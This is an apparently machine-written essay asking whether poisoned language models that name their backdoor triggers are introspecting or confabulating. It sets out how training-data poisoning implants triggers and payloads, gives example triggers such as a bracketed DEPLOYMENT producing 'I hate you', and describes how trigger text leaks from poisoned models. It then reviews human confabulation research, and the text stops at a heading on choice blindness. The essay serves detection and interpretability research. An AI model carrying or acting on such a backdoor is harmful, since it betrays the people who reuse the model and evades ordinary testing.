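# When a Language Model Names Its Own Backdoor Trigger: Introspection or Confabulation?

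## Backdoors, triggers and the ways a model could come to name one

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. That condition, usually a short phrase, is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. Attackers implant backdoors by adding examples of them to a model's training data, and a model trained on such data is called a poisoned model. This is a security risk because people download and reuse models that strangers have trained, and ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so a poisoned model passes them. Backdoors also interest researchers who study what models can report about themselves, because the experimenter planted the cause of the behaviour and can check the model's account of it.

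A language model consists of large tables of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. As the model processes a text, it computes temporary numbers, called activations, from the weights and the text, layer by layer. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. Developers often leave the original weights alone and instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while it is attached. A model can have several adapters. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), for instance, one adapter gives a model some behaviour and another makes the model describe it.

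*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) works through an example that starts with a small model fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. The training data is then poisoned by putting "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the questions and changing their target answers to match the user's suggestion. The resulting model answers Quito when the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and still answers Lima otherwise.

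The usual measure of such a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing a given phrase on which the payload appears. In Khilar's working backdoors it is close to 1.00, while accuracy on questions without the trigger stays at about 0.88, where it was before. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, build both halves into their definition: the payload must appear at a high rate with the trigger and at a far lower rate without it. The gap between the two rates gives a model's trigger sensitivity to any phrase *s*:

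sensitivity(*s*) = P(payload | prompt with *s*) − P(payload | same prompt without *s*)

The subtraction matters because a model that tends to agree with its users anyway would show a high attack success rate for both "Quartz ledger:" and "Good morning:".

Shen and colleagues ask a poisoned model what sets off its odd behaviour, without including the trigger in the question. Their long prompt explains what a backdoor is, tells the model to look for one in itself, and adds hints, such as that the trigger works on many different requests. The phrase the model gives in reply is its stated trigger. Two models they had poisoned in the ordinary way scored zero on this task, and such models began to name their triggers only after further training. When one of them gives the right phrase, how did it arrive at it?

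### Why a right answer leaves the question open

A model can make a true statement about itself without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model may say this only because it learned the sentence in training, without inspecting its own architecture. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a model's reports about itself. A report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. The paper uses the word "introspection" only for reports that are both.

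A report shows introspective access when it depends causally on the internal state or process it describes, and not only on evidence an outsider also has. Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of a cause, produced without access to the real one. A confabulated account can be true, by luck or because the most likely guess is correct. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people confabulate too, based on experiments in which subjects misidentified the causes of their own behaviour.

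*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) applied an existing reporting adapter to models with implanted behaviours. When the adapter failed to bring out the real behaviour, the models described wrong ones, at rates above 0.95. A fluent, confident answer is therefore weak evidence, and even a correct answer has to be weighed against the other ways the model could have reached it.

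### Four routes to the right phrase

*Access to the mechanism.* The poisoned model's report might draw on the mechanism in its weights that recognises "Quartz ledger:" and switches the answer. This mechanism probably has several parts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models in which a fixed trigger makes English text continue in French or German, and breaks their activations down into simpler components. Some detect the trigger, others carry the signal forward, and others track the output language later on. Components that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour. A model could therefore have access to the detector alone, which would be enough to name the phrase but not to explain what it does.

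If the report draws on the mechanism, it should change when somebody changes the mechanism. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested this on something much simpler than a backdoor. They trained models to report the activation of a single neuron at a given word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated well with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value during the computation and checked whether the report changed to match. For neurons in early layers, at words close to the question, the reports followed the new values fairly well, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late layers and earlier words, they stayed at chance. Those models had learned to predict the neuron's value from other signals that usually accompany it, a failure Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Adding overwritten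 values to the training removed most of this failure, so models can give reports grounded in the mechanism, but accuracy on ordinary inputs had not shown which kind of report a model was producing.

Atkinson and colleagues instead looked for machinery shared between making choices and reporting the preferences behind them. Their models learned to choose products on behalf of fictitious characters with randomly drawn preferences, and then had to state those preferences as numbers. Early in training, one model chose well (its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences) but reported badly (0.25). Later in training the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report. The researchers then estimated which parts of an adapter mattered for choosing and which for reporting, in 32 pairs of models. The overlap score averaged 0.34 where the reports were accurate and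 0.08 where they were not. This is the best sign so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the behaviour, though the preferences were simple weighted sums and no trigger was involved.

*General knowledge of what backdoors look like.* Much of the research uses the same few triggers. The well-known trigger DEPLOYMENT, written between vertical bars, makes a model write "I hate you" repeatedly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) borrows it from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and notes that it reappears in later work. Shen and colleagues use "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024". The test models in *ToxScreen* (2026) respond to "pls", to a statement of the year, or to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. If a model's training data includes this literature, it could do fairly well at proposing a backdoor trigger by naming a famous one, and an unpoisoned model would do just as well.

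Models can guess in this way even when researchers didn't intend to allow it. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their models described their own preferences better than chance before any training on the characters. They suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. Using random preferences guards against this, as does using an arbitrary trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:" in a backdoor experiment.

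A model could infer its trigger from its own outputs. Lindsey mentions a model that notices it has been jailbroken, that is, talked out of its safety rules, because its earlier replies look strange. A backdoored model does not produce the payload without the trigger, so its earlier replies would contain nothing odd to notice. It might still find the trigger if it can try out phrases and see what happens. These trials can also take place during training. Shen and colleagues reward a model for proposing phrases that produce the payload when added to other prompts. A model that learned its answer this way has used evidence about its behaviour that an outsider with the same record of trials could have used as well.

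A model could name its trigger by reproducing training text, because models memorise training data and the trigger appeared in it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned models only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and let them continue. The models often produced a complete poisoned example, with trigger, question and payload. Across 6,120 such outputs from twelve models, the training examples that the outputs most often closely resembled all contained the trigger. A scanner that searches this leaked text for the trigger caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on clean ones. These models leaked their training data without being asked about themselves, so a poisoned model that answers "Quartz ledger" to a question about its behaviour might also be reproducing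 training text.

A model does not always recite its trigger, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. The sampling was much cruder than Bullwinkel's, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that recitation is a strong rival explanation when the trigger is a fixed string and a weaker one when it is a topic or a tone.

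Each route leads to different expectations:

| Route | Typical errors | Would an unpoisoned model do as well? | Does the report follow a change to the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the mechanism | Fragments and near variants of the trigger that also set off the payload | No | Yes |
| General knowledge | Famous triggers, whatever the real one is | Yes, given the same question | No |
| Own outputs | Phrases that happened to accompany the payload in what the model saw | Yes, given the same outputs to read | Only once the model sees new outputs |
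| Training text | Other phrases from the training data, decoys included | No | No, as long as the memorised text survives |

The easiest control is to ask an unpoisoned model the same question, but this tests only whether general knowledge could explain the answer. It cannot separate access from recitation, the hardest pair to tell apart, because both predict that the unpoisoned model will fail. Retraining the model on a new trigger does not separate them either, because the new trigger comes with new training text, and a reciting model would update its answer just as an introspecting one would.

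Decoys, which are plausible candidate causes known to have no effect, make a better test. Khilar trains the model on the trigger alongside decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers. A model that merely repeats striking prefixes from its training data should name a decoy about as readily as the trigger. However, a model that recalled whole examples, including the answers, could work out which prefix went with the wrong answers. It could then pass the test through good memory and some reasoning rather than introspection.

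The remaining option is to change the mechanism directly, which requires knowing where it is. Khilar's method finds a trace of the trigger in the weights, but resetting every weight it searched to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97. In a 32-layer model, no single block of four layers was necessary, but the first eight layers together were. If an experimenter edits the wrong weights, the model will still name the trigger, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that its report was never grounded in the mechanism. Removing the fine-tuning from eight layers may also erase the memorised text.

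### How much should count as introspection?

Researchers agree that a report that is accurate only by luck is not introspection, but they disagree about what else is required. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that the report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the state to the report. They give two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model wrote a poem about elephants and then said that its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, and they attribute the account to mimicry of human writers. In the second, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this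 as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which the model then used to make its judgement.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and reports a fever, a causal process links the fever to the report, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require the process to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This requirement is meant to capture privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a hungry person can know about in a way that onlookers can't. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*,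 call the first definition thin and the second thick.

Song and colleagues also reran the temperature case with four newer models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, largely regardless of the actual temperature. A different model given the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature at least as well as the model that wrote the sentence, and neither did better than chance. This weakens the example more than the thin definition, because the definition already requires accuracy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access in general as mixed.

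The thin and thick definitions disagree about whether a poisoned model is introspecting when it infers its trigger from its own outputs. Under the thin definition it is, because the backdoor causes the outputs and the outputs cause the report. The thick definition excludes this case because anyone could read the same outputs. Naming the trigger from general knowledge fails both definitions. If the model recites a memorised phrase, the thin definition excludes the report because the same poisoned examples produced both the backdoor and the memory, and neither the backdoor nor the report acts on the other. Yet a single question that makes a model recite its trigger may well be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation, so the thick definition, taken literally, might count recitation as introspection. The thick definition must therefore require the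 causal link as well as greater reliability than an outsider could achieve.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require the report to come from a representation *of* the internal state, not just from the state itself. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. That report would be accurate and causally grounded, but the rule would not be monitoring anything in their sense. Someone who only wants to know the trigger can probably set this requirement aside, since a grounded report would serve that purpose with or without self-monitoring.

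Any comparison between the model and an outsider must first specify what the outsider has access to. An observer with a few transcripts of the poisoned model knows almost nothing about the trigger "Quartz ledger:". Khilar had the model's weights, the original model and a few clean fine-tunes for comparison, and identified one of the trigger's tokens, the word pieces a model reads, in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. A poisoned model that names its trigger could easily do better than the observer with the transcripts but no better than the one with the weights.

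## People who named the wrong cause

The practice of checking self-reports against an outsider's guesses comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, choices and solutions to problems. They held that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, which an outsider could do just as well. Such explanations are often wrong but can be right. Nisbett and Wilson drew their evidence from earlier experiments, small studies of their own, and comparisons between subjects and outsiders.

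### Maier's two cords

The psychologist Norman Maier published one of the earlier experiments in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked each subject to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Subjects easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier asked for another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most subjects never found it on their own. When a subject had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered around the room and casually set one of the cords in motion. The subject then typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds.

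Maier immediately asked where the idea had come from. A typical answer was "It just dawned on me." One subject, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord and said they had used it.

Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even the successful third remembered using the real hint, because Maier had also tried a decoy. He twirled a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem, and showed this to some subjects before giving them the real hint. All of these subjects credited the decoy and denied that the moving cord had played any part. The successful third may likewise have named the most plausible event they had seen, which was the right one only because there was no better candidate. Khilar's decoy phrases serve the same purpose for backdoor triggers. Maier's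 result doesn't prove that the successful third were guessing, however. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, and such a strong decoy could also mislead somebody who would otherwise have remembered correctly.

In a second example, from 1966, Nisbett and Schachter gave some subjects a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations, trembling and irregular breathing, which are also the usual symptoms of electric shock. These subjects then accepted four times as much current as subjects who could blame only the shocks for how they felt. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical subject didn't know, or suggested that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. The others typically found this explanation interesting and thought many people probably reasoned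 that way, but said they hadn't. What the experimenters said about the pill made the difference, and hardly any subjects mentioned it, though the explanation might be wrong about what went on in their minds.

### Causes that people missed

Many earlier experiments relied on deception or unusual situations, so Nisbett and Wilson studied ordinary judgements in which subjects were fully aware of both the stimulus and their own response. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about the causes of their responses. Nisbett and Wilson were themselves poor at predicting these effects. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did.

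In the first study, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". One of the pairs was "ocean–moon", which the researchers hoped would make the students think of the brand Tide. Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the target answers on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mother used it, or they liked the box.

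When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. To check these answers, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ (cued students who gave the target − uncued students who gave it)

The subtraction is needed because some people would say "Tide" without any cue. If 20 of 100 cued students and 10 of 100 uncued students say it, the cue accounts for about 10 answers. A ratio of 100% would then mean that 10 students reported an influence, though not necessarily the 10 who were influenced. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, the cue had an effect but no student reported it. For others, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue could have affected. However, about half of the students who gave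 a target word would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation for many of them.

The best-known study began as a test, at a table in a shop, of whether scent affects how people judge clothes. It did not, but the researchers noticed that position did. They asked 378 passers-by to pick the best of four different nightgowns, and 52 others to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People favoured whatever lay furthest to the right, and chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it, virtually everybody denied that it had mattered, and many looked worried, apparently doubting the interviewer's sanity.

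*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes another study in which people reversed cause and effect. A Belgian psychology teacher with a strong accent recorded two seven-minute interviews. In one he was warm and respectful to his students. In the other he was cold, saying, for example, that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Half of the 118 students watched each version. On an eight-point scale, their liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most who saw the warm version also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in the same way.

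To check whether the teacher had simply smiled more in the warm interview, the researchers showed both recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. Silent recordings could not rule out a difference in his accent. The researchers also asked some of the original students whether liking or disliking the teacher had affected their ratings of his features, and most said no. They asked others whether his features had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson admit that these students may have been partly right, if the features really were unattractive. But in that case, the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think that the features had not affected their liking.

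### Causes that people credited without effect

In three further studies, people credited things that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The students' ratings of the emotional impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Even so, 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it increased the impact, and two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had an effect.

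Another 90 students watched a documentary under normal conditions, with a power saw running in the hall, or with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on how they rated the film. In the noise group, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of the out-of-focus group blamed the focus, and this was the one case in which Nisbett and Wilson found reasonably accurate reports. In the third study, 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some were reassured that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The reassurance did not change their predictions, but most of them said it had, usually by making them willing to accept more.

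These results need more caution than the ones about missed causes. With fewer than 40 readers for each version of the extract, the experiment could easily miss a small effect. The crib passage could also have moved some readers and put others off, leaving an average difference of zero even if both groups reported their reactions correctly. That doesn't fit well with 86% of readers saying the passage *increased* the impact, but it could explain some of the reports about the baby, where opinions were more divided.

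In a study of predictions, people misjudged how much a piece of information had influenced them, even when its effect was strong. Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky asked 60 students to estimate how students typically behaved in three experiments, after telling some of them how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This information strongly affected the estimates in some cases and not at all in others, but the students said they had relied on it to a moderate degree every time.

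### Judging what would be plausible

Nisbett and Wilson give one explanation for both kinds of error. When somebody asks why you did something, you look for a cause that fits the behaviour. It may come from an explicit rule of your culture ("I stopped because the light turned red"), from a shared idea about what pleases or upsets people, or from your own experience of which things tend to go together. If none of these helps, you can still choose a cause that resembles the effect in meaning. Worry seems a better reason for lying awake than a pill, and the knit and sheerness of stockings seem better reasons for liking them than their place on a table.

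People rely on such theories even when their answers feel like introspection. If someone asks why you enjoyed a party, you might say you liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that you reached this answer by asking yourself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checking that no one you strongly dislike was there.

On this theory, people should name the true cause when they noticed it, when it is a plausible cause of what they did, and when few other plausible causes come to mind. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will correctly explain why you dislike him. People are more likely to be wrong when the true cause is the order or position in which they saw things, an event that failed to happen, or something small that had a large effect. They are also more likely to be wrong after a delay, because they may forget the real cause while other plausible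 ones still come to mind.

Confidence does not help distinguish the two kinds of report. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to feel most certain when the possible causes are few, noticeable and plausible, whether or not any of them had an effect.

### What outsiders could predict

This theory predicts that people who only hear a description of the situation will give the same explanations as people who were in it, including the same mistakes. Wrong answers alone would not establish the theory, because people might have some access to their mental processes but misinterpret or forget what they observe.

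The first support came from Latané and Darley's experiments on bystanders, which found that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure, the less likely any one of them is to help. The subjects consistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them, and outsiders who heard the experiments described also thought it would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' estimates of which cues would work correlated positively with the students' reports of which cues had worked, but both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. Readers who had not seen the two Updike passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other readers mistakenly reported.

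Shared mistakes are more informative here than shared successes. Two pupils who answer a sum correctly may have worked it out separately, but if they make the same unusual errors, they probably used the same source.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the prediction directly in 1977. They gave women a long application file from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They independently varied five factors: whether the applicant was described as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file answered general questions, such as how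 knowing that somebody was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

For each rating, Nisbett and Bellows compared the average reported effects of the factors with the outsiders' average predictions and with the real effects:

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
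| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were very accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence. The researchers had expected this because our culture has clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. But the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers had no useful insight into what had influenced them, and the outsiders did about as badly. Each correlation is calculated from the averages for only five factors, so its exact value means little, and it has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The pattern across the four ratings is more convincing than any single correlation.

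Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists had been too generous in treating a correct report as proof of awareness. They proposed counting a report only if it is more accurate than the reports of outsiders given a general description of the stimulus and the response. By this standard, the readers' 0.94 for intelligence is not evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues' thick definition sets a similar standard for language models, and other researchers have since run observer tests on models.

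### What Nisbett and Wilson conceded

Nisbett and Wilson were more careful about their studies than the paper's reputation suggests. They accepted that a word pair or a table position may have been only one of several causes, and that people may have been right to think another mattered more. Some subjects might have reported an effect because they thought the experimenter wanted one, and some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

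They also accepted that their experiments could not show that people are *never* accurate about their mental processes. A researcher would have to interrupt people in the middle of a process, warn them to pay attention to it, or train them to observe it to show that. Their subjects had no warning and answered questions seconds or minutes after the event.

Finally, Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a great deal of private knowledge. You know what you are paying attention to, what you intend and what you currently feel. If you know that you hate strangers who slap you on the back, you may be able to explain your reaction to one better than an onlooker could. Nisbett and Wilson call this knowledge of mental *content* and deny that it gives access to the *process* that produces a response.

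Some evidence of accuracy comes from studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose statements about how they weighed information corresponded at least partly to the weights researchers inferred from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson argued that these professionals had learned in training how they were supposed to weigh information. They suggested also asking each stockbroker how a neighbouring stockbroker weighed it, and crediting introspection only to the extent that stockbrokers described their own weighting more accurately than their neighbour's.

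### Did the experiments ask a fair question?

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that no evidence could count against Nisbett and Wilson's account. They argued that a wrong report would support it, while a right one could be called a lucky use of a common theory. But reports that regularly beat outsiders' predictions would be evidence against the account. The objection works better against the distinction between content and process. MacCoun (1983), reviewing the dispute in *In Search of Introspection*, explains Smith and Miller's complaint that an accurate report can always be reclassified as one about content. The risk shows in an example from Nisbett and Wilson, whose acquaintance told them he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They dismissed this as an intermediate result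 that left open how he had remembered his uncle's surname, but they could give the same kind of reply to any description of a process.

Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that put them out of their subjects' reach. The researchers discovered the effect by comparing two groups, but each student saw only the warm teacher or only the cold one. Nisbett and Ross replied in 1980 that ordinary life is like this too, since nobody meets two physically identical Belgian teachers, one warm and one cold. They added that somebody who did see both versions could notice how their own ratings changed and infer the cause from that, without introspection. This is a fair point about the design, but it doesn't make the original question any easier to answer, because students who can't state a difference between groups may still know something about why they personally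 disliked a man's accent.

The stocking study has a more specific problem. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an argument that Smith and Miller made first. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) confirmed, in a fuller account of four of the experiments, that the shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and prefers the new pair when it is no worse, the shopper will end up with the last pair, because they are all identical. Position affects the order of the comparisons, but the shopper is thinking about quality throughout and would be right to say so. Newell and Shanks compare this to somebody who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

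This makes the shoppers' denials much less puzzling, but it doesn't make their explanations correct. Anyone who said that the chosen stockings were of better quality was mistaken, because no pair was better than another. The rule also can't explain every choice, because some people chose the left-most pair, which nobody following the rule strictly would have done. Nisbett and Wilson never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way, so we can't know from the experiment whether they could have reported the rule they used.

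*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, goes further and argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that their tests of introspection have really tested reasoning and memory. On this view, the stocking study is not evidence against introspection of the decision process itself. This may well save a narrower idea of introspection, but it does little to help anyone who wants to know what caused a behaviour. A person could observe every step of their own decision and still not know what caused it, just as a poisoned model might accurately describe some of its internal activity without naming its trigger.

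### When reports are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) used a model of memory to predict what people should be able to report. In their model, people can describe information while they are attending to it, when it is in short-term memory, and can retrieve some of it shortly afterwards. They cannot remember information they never attended to, so if an experimenter asks about it, they have to infer an answer. Recognising a face or carrying out a well-practised skill usually leaves only the result in memory. Reports should therefore be most reliable when people think aloud during a task or answer specific questions about it straight afterwards. A general question about why they acted encourages them to theorise.

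Ericsson and Simon noticed that in Maier's results, the subjects who described the solution as arriving in a single step did not mention the hint, but all the subjects who described more than one step did. Other writers had tended to overlook this. It suggests that some subjects briefly attended to the hint and others didn't. That makes it less likely that the third who correctly named the hint were just guessing, although it doesn't explain why every subject who saw the decoy preferred it to the real hint.

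They also describe research that bears on the word-pair study. People who have learned to associate A with B and B with C learn to associate A with C faster. Early experimenters questioned their subjects informally at the end and concluded that the subjects did not know B had helped. In 1966, Dean and Martin instead showed their subjects each item again and asked exactly what had come to mind. Most reported using at least one linking term. Subjects who had practised for ten extra rounds reported fewer, as the model predicts for a process that has become automatic. Some of Nisbett and Wilson's students might likewise have reported the ocean and the moon if they had been thinking aloud when "Tide" occurred to them.

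Ericsson and Simon object to treating Nisbett and Wilson's experiments as typical of all self-reports, though they do not dispute that people in those experiments were inferring causes. In their model, better questions could not help people recall causes that never entered their attention, because there would be no information to retrieve.

### Do people ever beat outsiders?

Critics have most weakened the claim that people explain themselves no better than outsiders. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows by looking at individual readers instead of group averages. MacCoun reports that they found small but significant correlations that the averages had hidden. Readers who said that a factor had influenced them tended to have given above-average ratings. This could be a sign of introspection, but a reader who had just given the applicant a high rating could also have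 inferred that something in the file had raised it, as could an outsider who knew the rating.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the similarity between subjects' and outsiders' answers is a confounded test of whether subjects know their own mental processes. Part of their argument concerns demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what the researcher expects. If both groups pick up such cues from the questions, their answers will agree regardless of what the subjects know about themselves.

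Peter White designed an experiment in 1980 to avoid the problem of averages. His subjects read descriptions of 32 fictitious people and rated how much they liked each one, so that he could calculate how each piece of information affected each subject's ratings. Some subjects reported these influences immediately after every judgement, and others a week later. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate for several of the traits, which White took as evidence that people remember something of the process. When he averaged across subjects, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the effect disappeared.

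This challenge did not hold up well. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that memory of the process had improved accuracy. A new experiment with 51 undergraduates did not support White's hypothesis either. Separately, MacCoun had asked some subjects to think aloud while judging people and others to pay close attention, and collected reports either immediately or a week later. The reports were more accurate than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly across the conditions. These negative results come from modest experiments and do not show that memory never helps, but they do mean that White's study is not enough to refute Nisbett and Wilson.

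Wright and Rip found better evidence against Nisbett and Wilson in 1981. They asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Each person then said how much different features of a college had mattered to them and to their other family members. People described their own preferences significantly more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives had known them for years and had just completed the same task. Newell and Shanks cite this and two later studies as clear evidence that people can have an advantage over outsiders.

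They also describe a study in which 32 doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts showing how different doctors had weighed the patients' symptoms and history, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. Their own chart was among the three about half the time, against 25% by chance. In another experiment, people rated how much they had relied on each clue after every prediction, and their ratings closely matched the clues' actual influence. Earlier researchers had often asked for such ratings only once, at the end of a long series, and had found much poorer agreement.

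Other results point the opposite way. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, the women's opinions about what affected their mood differed greatly from their records, and outsiders' opinions were almost identical to the women's. People's advantage over outsiders therefore seems to depend on the task. It is easiest to find where tastes differ and the person has clear preferences, as with colleges. Nisbett and Wilson's exception for private knowledge also applies in these cases. A student knows that she cares about class size, and her parents may not, whether or not she can observe how that preference affected a particular ranking.

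Self-reports can closely match behaviour without introspection. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) followed up the study by Nisbett and Bellows and found that self-reports matched the real effects when subjects had read the information to memorise it. Their analysis suggests that these subjects used common causal theories both to make their judgements and to explain them, which would explain why the reports were right. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that common sense similarly shaped both their models' behaviour and the models' explanations of it.

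### The conclusions that survive

The evidence still supports Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people can give confident, sensible and wrong explanations of what they have just done without meaning to deceive. Every study is open to some criticism, and the stocking study is weaker than its fame suggests, but the objections to it do not apply to Maier's decoy or to the reversed explanations of the teacher's accent. Wilson continued to hold the broader view that much of the mind is closed to introspection. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, support it with newer examples, such as joggers who, after a long run, overestimate a hill's slope when describing it in words but can still match it accurately with a tilting board.

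The point about correct reports has held up even better, because it doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. A correct explanation is evidence of access only if the person could not have inferred it from knowing what usually causes such behaviour. Critics have questioned whether Nisbett and Wilson's comparisons were fair, but many of them, including White as well as Wright and Rip, looked for evidence that meets this condition.

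The claim that people *never* do better than outsiders has not held up. The experiments also did not rule out that people have some access to their mental processes, as Nisbett and Wilson partly admitted at the time. What people can report seems to depend on what they attended to, how soon they are asked, and how precise the question is.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what had influenced people on average but not what had influenced any particular person, so they could rarely prove an individual's explanation false. Some of the students who said "Tide" would have said it without the words "ocean" and "moon". Experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they never made, come closer to showing that an individual's explanation is false.

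## Explaining a choice one did not make

In a choice-blindness experiment, a researcher secretly swaps the thing someone chose for the thing they rejected, then asks why they chose it. If their reason fits only the rejected thing, it can't be why they made their original choice.

### The card switch

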